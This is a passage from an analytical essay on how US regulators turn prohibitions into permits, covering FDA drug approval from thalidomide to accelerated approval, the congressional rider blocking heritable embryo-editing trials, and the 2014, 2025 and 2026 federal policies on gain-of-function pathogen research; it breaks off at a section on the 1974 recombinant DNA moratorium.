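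The amendments also required evidence that a drug works, and Congress applied this to drugs that companies had brought to market since 1938. The FDA spent more than twenty years checking them. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, or about 31%. All of these had been sold under a law that required evidence only of safety, so the figure shows how many ineffective drugs can reach the market when a regulator doesn't check whether they work. It doesn't measure how many the FDA missed by failing to respond to applications.

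### Thalidomide

The 1962 amendments passed because of thalidomide, a sedative that Americans couldn't buy. It was already available in dozens of countries when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, one of a handful of medical officers at the FDA. The agency's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says she refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. The application would have taken effect if she had set it aside, so she kept telling Merrell that it was incomplete, and each new submission started another sixty-day review period.

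In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors suspected it caused severe birth defects. Merrell dropped its American application the following March.

Max Tegmark said in a debate with Dean Ball, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, that thalidomide caused "over 100,000 American babies" to be born without arms or legs. That is about ten times the usual estimate for the whole world, which *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* gives as more than 10,000 affected children. The FDA's official count for the United States was 17, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, and in about half of those cases the drug came from overseas.

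The official count is probably too low. Jennifer Vanderbes, a writer quoted in Scientific American, estimates that about 100 American survivors are alive today, not counting babies who were stillborn or died young. Jean Grover, a survivor, says about five babies with similar injuries were born in 1962 at the same Cincinnati hospital, not far from Merrell. Grover can't prove her mother took the drug, because neither the doctor nor the company kept the necessary records. But even several hundred cases would be a tiny fraction of Tegmark's number.

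The correct figures support his argument for an approval agency better than the wrong figure does. Americans largely escaped the disaster because a reviewer could refuse approval before the drug went on sale.

The American injuries that did occur show a different weakness. The 1938 Act exempted, in a single sentence, drugs meant only for research by qualified experts. Merrell used the exemption to hand out more than 2.5 million tablets, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, more than 1,200 doctors received them, but the FDA knew of only the 37 Merrell had listed in its application. In August 1962 the agency estimated that nearly 20,000 patients had taken the drug, 624 of them while pregnant. More than a third of the doctors it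 interviewed hadn't followed up with their patients.

These patients often didn't know they were in an experiment. When a senator asked the FDA's commissioner whether a patient could receive a highly experimental drug without consenting, the commissioner answered that it was up to the doctor.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug bill that grew out of an investigation into price fixing. His office gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page in July 1962, and the bill became law in October. The law is best known for requiring proof of effectiveness, but this had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new conditions on research would have helped. Before anyone gave a drug to people, the government could now require evidence from animal and other tests, along with signed agreements from the doctors and proper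 records. Doctors also had to get their patients' consent, unless they thought this was not feasible or against the patient's interests.

### Permission to run a trial

The prohibition covers shipping a new drug across state lines for any purpose, so a company needs an exemption even to send pills to the doctors running a trial. Under the present statute, the company sends the FDA the design of the trial, the results of earlier tests, and information about the drug's chemistry and manufacture. The trial doesn't need the FDA's approval and may begin 30 days after the agency receives these documents.

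If the agency finds an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, it can impose a "clinical hold", which prevents a trial from starting or stops one already under way. It must give its reasons in writing. If the company asks the agency to lift the hold and sends supporting information, the agency must answer within 30 days and again give its reasons.

If the agency does nothing, the trial can go ahead, just as sales could under the 1938 law.

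| | Sale under the 1938 law | Sale under present law | Trial under present law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company show? | Safety | Safety and effectiveness | Enough about safety to justify the trial |
| How long does the agency have? | 60 days, or up to 180 if it postpones | 180 days, unless the company agrees to more | 30 days |
| What holds if the agency does nothing? | The company may sell | The company may not sell | The trial may begin |

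The difference makes sense if a mistake at the trial stage does less harm. Carpenter and Ezell describe the usual sequence, in which Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people who don't have the disease, and Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who do. Phase I typically involves 20 to 80 people, Phase II up to a few hundred, and Phase III from several hundred to several thousand. A drug on sale may reach millions of people, and researchers don't monitor most of them.

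Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), in *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters*, found that only 13.8% of the drug programs that entered Phase I ended in approval. About six in seven therefore fail to meet the condition, often because the company itself gives up. Yet the system isn't generally described as a ban, which suggests that a difficult condition isn't enough to make people think of a rule as a ban.

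### What counts as proof

To get approval, a company must submit "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. For decades the FDA usually expected two such trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one, plus confirmatory evidence.

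Safety has no such definition. The agency must refuse a drug if the company hasn't tested it by "all methods reasonably applicable", or if the tests don't show that it is safe for the proposed use. No medicine is harmless, so reviewers have to weigh the risks against the benefits, and they will accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a hay fever pill.

If none of the grounds for refusal apply, the FDA must approve the drug. This is close to what German lawyers call a preventive ban, under which an applicant who qualifies has a right to the permit. But the FDA decides whether the grounds apply. If a company appeals a refusal to a federal court, the court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In practice, the right to approval depends heavily on the reviewers' scientific judgment.

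A company can reduce that uncertainty before it spends the money. It may ask for a meeting to agree on the design and size of its main trials, and the agency must put any agreement in writing. Once testing begins, the agreement stands unless the company consents to a change or the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific problem. This resembles what Henry and Ottaviani call "evaluator commitment", in which companies do more research because the evaluator can't keep raising its standard. However, the agreement covers how to run the trial, and the agency can still find the results unconvincing.

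When the FDA doesn't approve a drug, it normally sends the company a "complete response letter" rather than a formal refusal. The letter lists the problems with the application, and the company can fix them and resubmit. The FDA long kept these letters confidential, but in July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, which helps later applicants see what reviewers objected to in similar drugs. By contrast, a legislature that declines to lift a ban doesn't have to give reasons.

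### What a deadline is worth

The FDA has often missed its 180-day deadline, and courts haven't always forced it to catch up. In 1991 the generic drug company Barr Laboratories asked a federal appeals court to enforce the deadline for generic drugs. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, the court agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order faster action, reasoning that the order would only move Barr's applications ahead of other companies'. The legal deadline did little for applicants while the agency had too few reviewers.

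Congress dealt with that in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies for reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. In return, the agency commits to targets, such as deciding 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drugs within 10 months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority ones within 6 months. The targets allow more time than the statute does, but the agency mostly meets them.

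Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. The fees paid for many more reviewers, though they weren't the only change over that period. The time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years, which supports Carpenter and Ezell's point that most of the burden of approval comes from the experiments.

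Deadlines can also lead an agency to make bad decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by other researchers found a similar pattern. If reviewers do rush, owing companies an answer by a fixed date makes approvals less safe, a problem that a ban with no deadline avoids.

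In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher that would shorten some reviews to one or two months. It said it would give vouchers to companies whose work served national priorities, including making drugs in the United States. Every applicant still has a right to an answer, but officials now have wide discretion over who gets one quickly. A company could lose most of a year's head start to a competitor because of that choice.

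In February 2026 the FDA's leaders also announced that they would usually require one main trial with confirmatory evidence, instead of two main trials. They didn't need a new law, because the statute had allowed this since 1997. The change shows how far an agency can change the conditions for lifting a ban without asking Congress.

### Taking approval back

After approval, the company can keep selling a drug unless the agency acts. The agency must withdraw the drug if the old and new evidence together no longer show that it is safe or effective, so the company still bears the burden of proof. But the agency has to start the process, notify the company and offer a hearing, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime.

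Under the statute's emergency exception, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterward if the Secretary finds an imminent hazard to public health. Only the Secretary, or an acting Secretary when no Secretary is available, may use this power. The Secretary used it in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused deaths.

Withdrawal matters most for drugs that the FDA approved on incomplete evidence. Since 1992 it has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions when a trial shows an effect, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients do better.

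One such drug was Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019 the company published its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, which found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company objected, and the agency didn't complete the withdrawal until April 2023. Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for more than three years after its confirmatory trial failed.

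In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval. Even so, the Makena case shows the risk of granting licenses generously at first on the assumption that the authority can always revoke them. Once a drug is approved, delay earns the company money instead of costing it money.

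### Two kinds of mistake

An agency can approve a drug it should have blocked, or block one it should have approved. The first mistake has visible victims, but people harmed by the second usually never learn that a treatment could have existed.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs the 1962 amendments had kept off the market. He used the relationship between market size and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many companies would have introduced afterward under the old law. He predicted about 41 a year, but the actual number from 1963 to 1970 was about 16 a year, roughly 60% fewer. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless ones, and concluded that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved.

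The decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, though, and Peltzman had no second country for comparison. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) used Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They counted new drugs per dollar of research and found that this fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not adopted the American rules. If American companies would otherwise have suffered the same threefold fall, the amendments account for the remaining factor of

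6 / 3 = 2.

On this estimate, the American rules roughly halved what each research dollar produced, a large effect but much smaller than the American figures alone suggest. Britain had also begun safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation in both countries.

Both studies suggest that demanding more evidence can considerably reduce the number of new products, even when every applicant will get an answer. Neither shows that an application process is useless, since companies were still bringing out about 16 new drugs a year.

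To study the opposite mistake, Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), they looked for withdrawals for safety reasons, new label warnings of the most serious kind, and FDA safety alerts. After a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 products, or 32%, had at least one of these events. The first typically came about four years after approval. These events were more common among products with accelerated approval and among those approved close to a deadline.

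It would be wrong to read this as a 32% error rate. Companies withdrew only 3 of the products, and most of the other events led to a warning about a drug that was still worth taking. Some of the dangers were also too rare for any ordinary trial to find. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a

0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74

chance, or 74%, of seeing no case at all. More testing before approval would catch some of these problems, but at the price of the delays and lost drugs that worried Peltzman.

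Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat considered both mistakes together in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). A standard drug trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. They used data on the death and disability caused by each of 25 deadly diseases to work out what chance would do the least total harm for each one.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that companies test 100 useful drugs and 100 useless ones, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the useful drugs under the usual standard. With trials of the same size, the regulator could keep that standard or accept a 25% chance that any given useless drug passes.

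| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 20 |
| 25% | 25 | about 1.7 |

The looser standard approves 22.5 more useless drugs and about 18.3 more useful ones. It is therefore better if rejecting a useful drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one. That is probably true for a disease that kills most patients within a year and has no good treatment. For a milder disease with several good treatments, approving a useless drug with nasty side effects could easily do more harm than rejecting a useful one.

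Isakov and colleagues similarly found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was between about 24% and 28%, so the usual 2.5% was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was between about 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was somewhat too lenient. These results are a serious objection to using one threshold for everything, although the FDA already makes allowances for deadly diseases, for example through accelerated approval, and a looser standard might weaken companies' incentive to run good trials. An agency can vary its standard this way if it judges each product separately, but not if it makes a single finding about a whole class.

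### A ban made by refusing applications

Congress has turned this licensing system into a ban for one kind of research without changing the prohibition in section 355. A company or clinic would need the research exemption to start a pregnancy with a human embryo that scientists had created or modified to carry a genetic change its descendants would inherit. Since December 2015, a condition, known as a rider, in the laws that fund the FDA has stopped the agency from considering requests for that exemption.

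FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes the version in the House's fiscal 2027 funding bill. Section 734 bars the agency from spending money to receive such an application and prevents any such application from going into effect. The blog suggests that this may be a step toward stricter limits, but the restriction is more than ten years old.

The rider needs its second part because of the rule about silence. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reading these applications, a clinic could have submitted one, waited 30 days and begun. The enacted versions prevent this by treating the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. By contrast, cutting off money to review applications to sell new drugs would be enough to keep a new drug off the market today, whereas under the 1938 law it would have allowed the drug onto the market after 60 days.

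The rider expires with the funding law that contains it, but Congress has kept renewing it. A temporary law that extends the previous year's funding normally extends its conditions too, so the restriction should remain in force in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, whether Congress enacts the House's version or relies on temporary funding. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

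The rider contains no standard, so no safety evidence can satisfy it. It even affects people who only want to discuss applying. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after a procedure that replaced the mother's faulty mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy, with a donor's. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. He asked the FDA for a meeting about doing such work in the United States, but the agency refused, and in 2017 it wrote to him that the law prevented it from accepting an application.

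Britain allows the same kind of treatment under license. Its fertility regulator licenses the clinic and considers each patient's case. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure. Britain and the United States forbid the treatment without permission in similar terms, but only British patients can ask for that permission.

The comparison doesn't prove that Americans would have had the treatment without the rider. Editing an embryo's genes is riskier and more controversial than replacing its mitochondria, and the FDA might have put every trial on hold. But it would then have had to explain the danger in writing and answer within 30 days if the researchers sent new evidence. Under the rider, researchers who solved the safety problems would still have to persuade Congress to leave the rider out of a spending bill.

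## Gain-of-function research: pauses that end when the government acts

In October 2014, and again in May 2025, the US federal government stopped funding certain experiments on dangerous pathogens until it had a new policy on them. This put American virologists in much the same position as the doctors who wanted to treat embryos. No experiment could meet the condition, so even a laboratory that proved its work safe had to wait for officials to finish the policy.

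In biology, "gain of function" covers any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The political argument concerns a much narrower set of experiments, those that could make a germ more contagious, more deadly or harder to treat, so that it might cause a pandemic if it escaped.

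The term "gain-of-function" entered public debate in 2011 because of two projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 seldom infected people, but the estimated death rate among those who caught it was about 60%.

Supporters of such work argue that flu viruses will mutate anyway, and that knowing which mutations to watch for helps vaccine makers. Critics answer that a laboratory worker could catch an altered virus and carry it home without knowing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.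 None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak definitely caused by this research, though one expert was convinced that it had caused COVID-19.

Scientists disagreed so much that it would have been hard to write a condition for lifting the pause like the flash boiler's thousand-hour test. The government chose a condition it could meet through its own action, whether or not the scientists ever agreed.

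### The 2014 pause

The first pause, on certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories. In answers to researchers' questions, the U.S. Government said the pause covered every influenza virus, including mild strains, but not studies of isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

When the pause began, officials stopped contract work that was already under way, but they only asked researchers with grants to stop. A researcher who had already received grant money could presumably carry on until it ran out.

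The U.S. Government hoped to finish the new policy in less than a year, with six months for a federal advisory board and a scientific conference to produce recommendations and three more for officials to write the policy. The board's recommendations came out in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy recommended the kind of review that departments should set up. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017), because its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had adopted such a review that day. The pause had lasted 1,159 days, more than three times the target.

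Even when a pause is meant to end with a single official act, people may not know which act counts. The original announcement promised an end to the pause "upon adoption of a federal gain-of-function policy". The White House document of January 2017 only gave departments a model to follow, though a virologist might well have thought it was that policy. Researchers who relied on NIH waited another 344 days for HHS to follow the model.

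In the meantime, researchers could ask the official who handled their grant or contract for an exception, and the head of the funding agency made the final decision in writing. The research had to be urgently necessary, so even a very safe experiment would be refused if it had no pressing purpose, though a risky one could be allowed during an emergency. The government promised to answer in a "timely way" but set no deadline.

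Accounts differ on how many projects the pause stopped. NIH first identified 18 that might be affected and warned that the number could change. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the pause affected 18 projects and contracts, 7 of which received exemptions. But *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, in Scientific American, reports that NIH director Francis Collins told reporters in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 proposed studies, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions. Both counts leave 11 projects without an exemption, so they may describe the same pause at different dates. In a July 2025 update, the Congressional Research Service could not determine with certainty which projects NIH had ultimately paused.

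Collins called the new review "just a way of regularizing the process" and didn't consider it "a particularly significant change". That is good evidence that a conditional ban is effectively a license. Officials reviewed projects one at a time both during the pause, when they let nearly half proceed, and after it.

The pause mattered more for the other 11 projects. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments had helped start the controversy, had to put on hold studies of two kinds of bird flu that had been approved before the pause. When the pause ended three years later, he was hoping to resubmit his proposals.

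It could also be hard to tell whether the pause applied to a project. In one NIH-funded experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into a bat coronavirus. The altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics think the pause should have covered this work. Others point out that the original bat virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment didn't make it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the pause didn't apply. Whether it applied depended on what the researchers should have expected before they began, and virologists could easily disagree about that.

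### Four reviews in seven years

From December 2017, a researcher could satisfy the government with evidence about a particular project. NIH accepted applications as usual, and scientific reviewers scored them without counting the danger against them. NIH staff then checked whether a project they wanted to fund might create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a germ that someone had made more contagious or more virulent and that would probably spread out of control and make many people seriously ill. If it might, a panel from across HHS reviewed the project before NIH decided whether to fund it.

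The panel considered whether the research was scientifically sound, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. Researchers also had to show that no safer method would answer the question as well. The panel's recommendation did not bind the funding agency, as The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* notes.

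Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had warned about accidents, called the formal process "a small step forward". But he thought a proper review would reject all such experiments, and he saw a loophole in the requirement that no safer method could answer the same question. Some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become very contagious, can be answered only by doing something dangerous, so experiments on them meet the requirement.

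By July 2025 the panel had reviewed only four projects. Researchers changed or removed parts of three to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth.

Officials exempted 7 or 10 projects during the pause, which lasted about three years, while the review that replaced it handled 4 in more than seven years. These counts don't show that the review was stricter, because the pause applied to any strain of influenza and the review only to pathogens likely to cause a pandemic. Many projects that needed an exemption before 2017 probably needed no special permission afterward.

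Some researchers may also have avoided the review. NIH's infectious disease institute lets them remove the part of a proposal that would require review, and HHS has not published how many proposals researchers withdrew after a referral. Officials may have overlooked other projects. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS develop standard terms so that staff would consistently identify proposals that need review, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

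In May 2024 the Office of Science and Technology Policy combined this review with separate rules on research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Under the new policy, a first category of work, involving listed germs and toxins, would need review by the research institution and the funding agency. A second category, involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, would need department-level review as well. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

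### The second pause

On May 5, 2025, the day before that could happen, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292. The order gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). It also called on agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States at least until then.

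NIH reacted more strictly than it had in 2014, when it kept accepting applications. Two days after the order, it announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June 2025 it suspended projects already under way. More than a year later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that all the projects the agency had flagged were still paused, but didn't give their number.

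The order also left a gap in the rules for other research. NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, which universities had spent months preparing to follow. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether research the policy would have covered still fell under the older rules.

The new policy was due on September 2, 2025. It is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order, and the White House released it on July 28. Researchers could do little about the missed deadline, because an executive order is normally an instruction from the president to the president's own officials, and outsiders can't enforce it in court the way an applicant can enforce a deadline Congress set.

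### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research is dangerous if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
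- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as so many sick people that hospitals can't cope.

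The policy treats "potential" cases differently. These are projects that could lead to one of the same outcomes and have similarly serious consequences. An agency may fund one only after a new review board has checked that it is not dangerous research.

In the review HHS began in 2017, a panel could decide that the benefits of making a more dangerous virus justified the risk. The new board must instead decide whether a project would be dangerous research at all, and it can approve only projects that would not be. Researchers must submit a plan with changes to the experiment that rule out dangerous research. Under the policy, this is "not a plan on how to allow for" such work.

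The policy also has no equivalent of the 2014 exception and doesn't let anyone waive the ban on the grounds that research is urgent. If an experiment responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, and its potential benefits exceed its risks, the head of an agency may ask the board for a faster review. The board should then finish within 30 days.

The benefits of research may still affect whether it counts as dangerous. According to a footnote to the definition, some research will help develop medicines and vaccines, and this should be weighed against the possible harm. The policy doesn't specify how much weight to give these benefits.

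Suppose a laboratory grows a flu virus in the presence of a new drug to find out which mutations let the virus survive. Doctors would want to know this before relying on the drug. But the experiment is designed to produce resistance to a treatment, one of the policy's listed outcomes, so the policy applies if the consequences could be serious. One reviewer might see little danger in a weak laboratory strain. Another might worry that someone could misuse a published list of the mutations, because the policy counts hazardous information as a possible harm.

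A researcher who wants to do such work must first declare in writing whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous. If it is either, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyze the risks and benefits before applying. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment, which the agency sends to the board. The board makes a recommendation, and the agency decides.

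The board should finish within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". Nothing happens if it takes longer, the agency has no deadline for its own decision, and the policy provides no appeal. The policy calls the board an independent third party, but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials may sit on it. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

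It may be hard for the board to keep to 90 days. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the germs and toxins listed in earlier rules on misuse. If a tenth of 250 such projects needed review, the board would receive

0.1 × 250 = 25

cases a year from NIH alone, compared with the old panel's four in more than seven years. The real number could be higher, because the new definition isn't limited to a list of pathogens.

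The penalties could also increase the board's workload. Researchers who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, and so can their institution. Each year the board may check up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls outside the rules. A cautious researcher with a borderline experiment would probably report it or choose a different one.

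### When the second pause ends

Under the new policy, the suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance on how they will apply the policy and the review board exists. Lifting the suspension had previously required one official act, and the policy added these two.

The policy contains three sets of deadlines. The dates below count from July 20, 2026.

| Deadline | Date | What must be ready |
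|---|---|---|
| 90 days | October 18, 2026 | The review board |
| 120 days | November 17, 2026 | Agencies' guidance to research institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 days | January 16, 2027 | Guidance specific to each agency, review committees at research institutions, and new terms for grants and contracts |

The policy mentions agency guidance twice, with different deadlines. NIH mentions only the 90- and 120-day deadlines, as does *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies. But the 180-day deadline is in the same paragraph as the rule on the suspension, and both passages refer to agencies issuing "implementation guidance", so an agency could argue that it has until January 2027.

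The first two dates had passed by December 5, 2026, apparently without any public notice that the board was operating or that agencies had issued their guidance. If the board doesn't exist yet, the suspension remains in force even at an agency that has completed every other step.

Projects won't restart automatically when the suspension ends. NIH says only that it can then process the flagged projects under the new policy. If the suspension ends on January 16, 2027, and the board takes 90 days to review a project it receives that day, the answer will come on April 16, about 22 months after NIH suspended the research. A five-year project would by then have lost more than a third of its time. The researcher's institution can add to the delay, because it may not forward a proposal until its committee and procedures are in place.

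### The six questions at each stage

The 2024 policy never took effect, so the table leaves it out.

| Question | 2014 pause | 2017 review | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | Researchers could apply to NIH and request exceptions | Researchers could apply, and NIH referred risky projects | NIH refused new applications | Researchers with "potential" cases; nobody with "dangerous" ones |
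| Who decides? | The government ended the pause; agency heads granted exceptions | The funding agency, after a panel's advice | The White House, by issuing a policy; then the agencies too | The funding agency, after the board's recommendation |
| By what standard? | A new policy exists, or the research is urgently necessary | Benefits justify the risks and no safer method would do | A new policy exists; then also guidance and a board | The research is not "dangerous" |
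| By when? | A goal of under one year | NIH's notice set no deadline | 120 days for the policy | The board aims for 90 days; the agency has no deadline |
| What holds if nobody decides? | No new money | No money | No money | No money |
| Can anyone withdraw permission? | The government described no procedure | Yes, as the 2025 suspension showed | There was no permission to withdraw | Yes, the agency can revoke funding |

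If nobody decides, the researcher gets no money at any of the four stages. The stages differ mainly in whether evidence about a particular experiment can change that. It could under the 2017 review, and it can for borderline cases under the 2026 policy. During either pause, a researcher could only hope for an exception or redesign the experiment so that the pause no longer applied.

Even the most open of these stages gives a researcher a weaker claim to approval than drug law gives a company. The FDA must approve a drug if it finds no ground for refusal, but nobody has a right to a research grant. Agencies have a general duty to decide applications for licenses that the law requires, but that duty probably doesn't extend to federal funding for an experiment that a scientist may lawfully do without it.

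### Supporters and critics

The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, welcomed the 2026 policy as the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) wrote that this research "can significantly endanger American lives". He also praised the policy's enforcement and independent reviews.

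The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the news service CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. But he saw the policy as a step toward getting other countries to meet American safety standards, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

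The policy doesn't forbid developing essential medical products, but a researcher testing a flu drug might not know in advance whether the experiment counts as product development or as dangerous research. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favor tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

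The dispute about wording matters more under a ban than it did under the 2017 review. If the old panel decided that a project fell within its definition, the researcher could still argue that the benefits justified the risk. Now a researcher whose project the new board considers dangerous can get federal money only by changing the experiment. That is an advantage for people who share Lipsitch's view that a review should reject such experiments, but a researcher whose question has no safe substitute would have to give it up or find other funding.

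### Private laboratories and computers

A funding rule may not reach research in the private sector. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place there, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the first pause ended, Lipsitch argued that the government should extend it to privately funded experiments. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute, and leaves officials to explore other options.

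The policy does put pressure on privately funded work at institutions that also take federal money. A university must check all its life sciences research against the definitions and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder every year, even if a company or charity pays for them. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, which NIH (2026) has proposed to replace, also reach privately funded work at the institutions it supports. But under the 2026 policy the government only "strongly" encourages a university to stop dangerous work that it doesn't fund. It gives similar encouragement to a company with no federal money, and warns that ignoring it may count against the company if it later seeks federal funding.

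Some pathogens are subject to a licensing law. Anyone who possesses a germ or toxin on the federal list of "select agents" must register, regardless of who funds the research, and the program that keeps the list can approve or refuse certain restricted experiments. In 2021 the government added to the list some laboratory-made combinations of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. But a private laboratory that altered an unlisted virus would not need this program's permission.

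The Congressional Research Service warns that strict funding rules could also push research to private companies or to countries with fewer restrictions. Fouchier's case suggests some limit to this, since he worked in the Netherlands and still had to pause experiments when his American funding stopped. But a scientist funded by another government could have gone ahead.

The 2014 pause, and perhaps the other pause, did not apply to work done only on computers unless it led to work with actual pathogens. The 2026 policy takes the same approach. Federally funded researchers may use software to design new forms of biological agents, as long as no foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The Office of Science and Technology Policy must also set up a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet. For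 now, a team could use federal money to design an altered virus but would need at least the board's review before using federal money to make it. A private laboratory could make the same virus without that review, unless the virus was on the select agent list.

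## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that became a permit system

The two pauses on gain-of-function research had conditions that only officials could meet. In 1974 biologists themselves halted some recombinant DNA experiments. About seven months later, when they still knew very little about the danger, they replaced the ban with graded permission. Much of the evidence that the danger was small came later, some of it from experiments that the graded rules allowed. People often cite the halt as a success, but in their account the scientists learned that the danger was small first and then relaxed the rules step by step.

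Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. Talbot notes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece usually adds less than a thousandth to the bacterium's DNA, so the resulting cell is far from an even mix of two species.

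### The letter of July 1974

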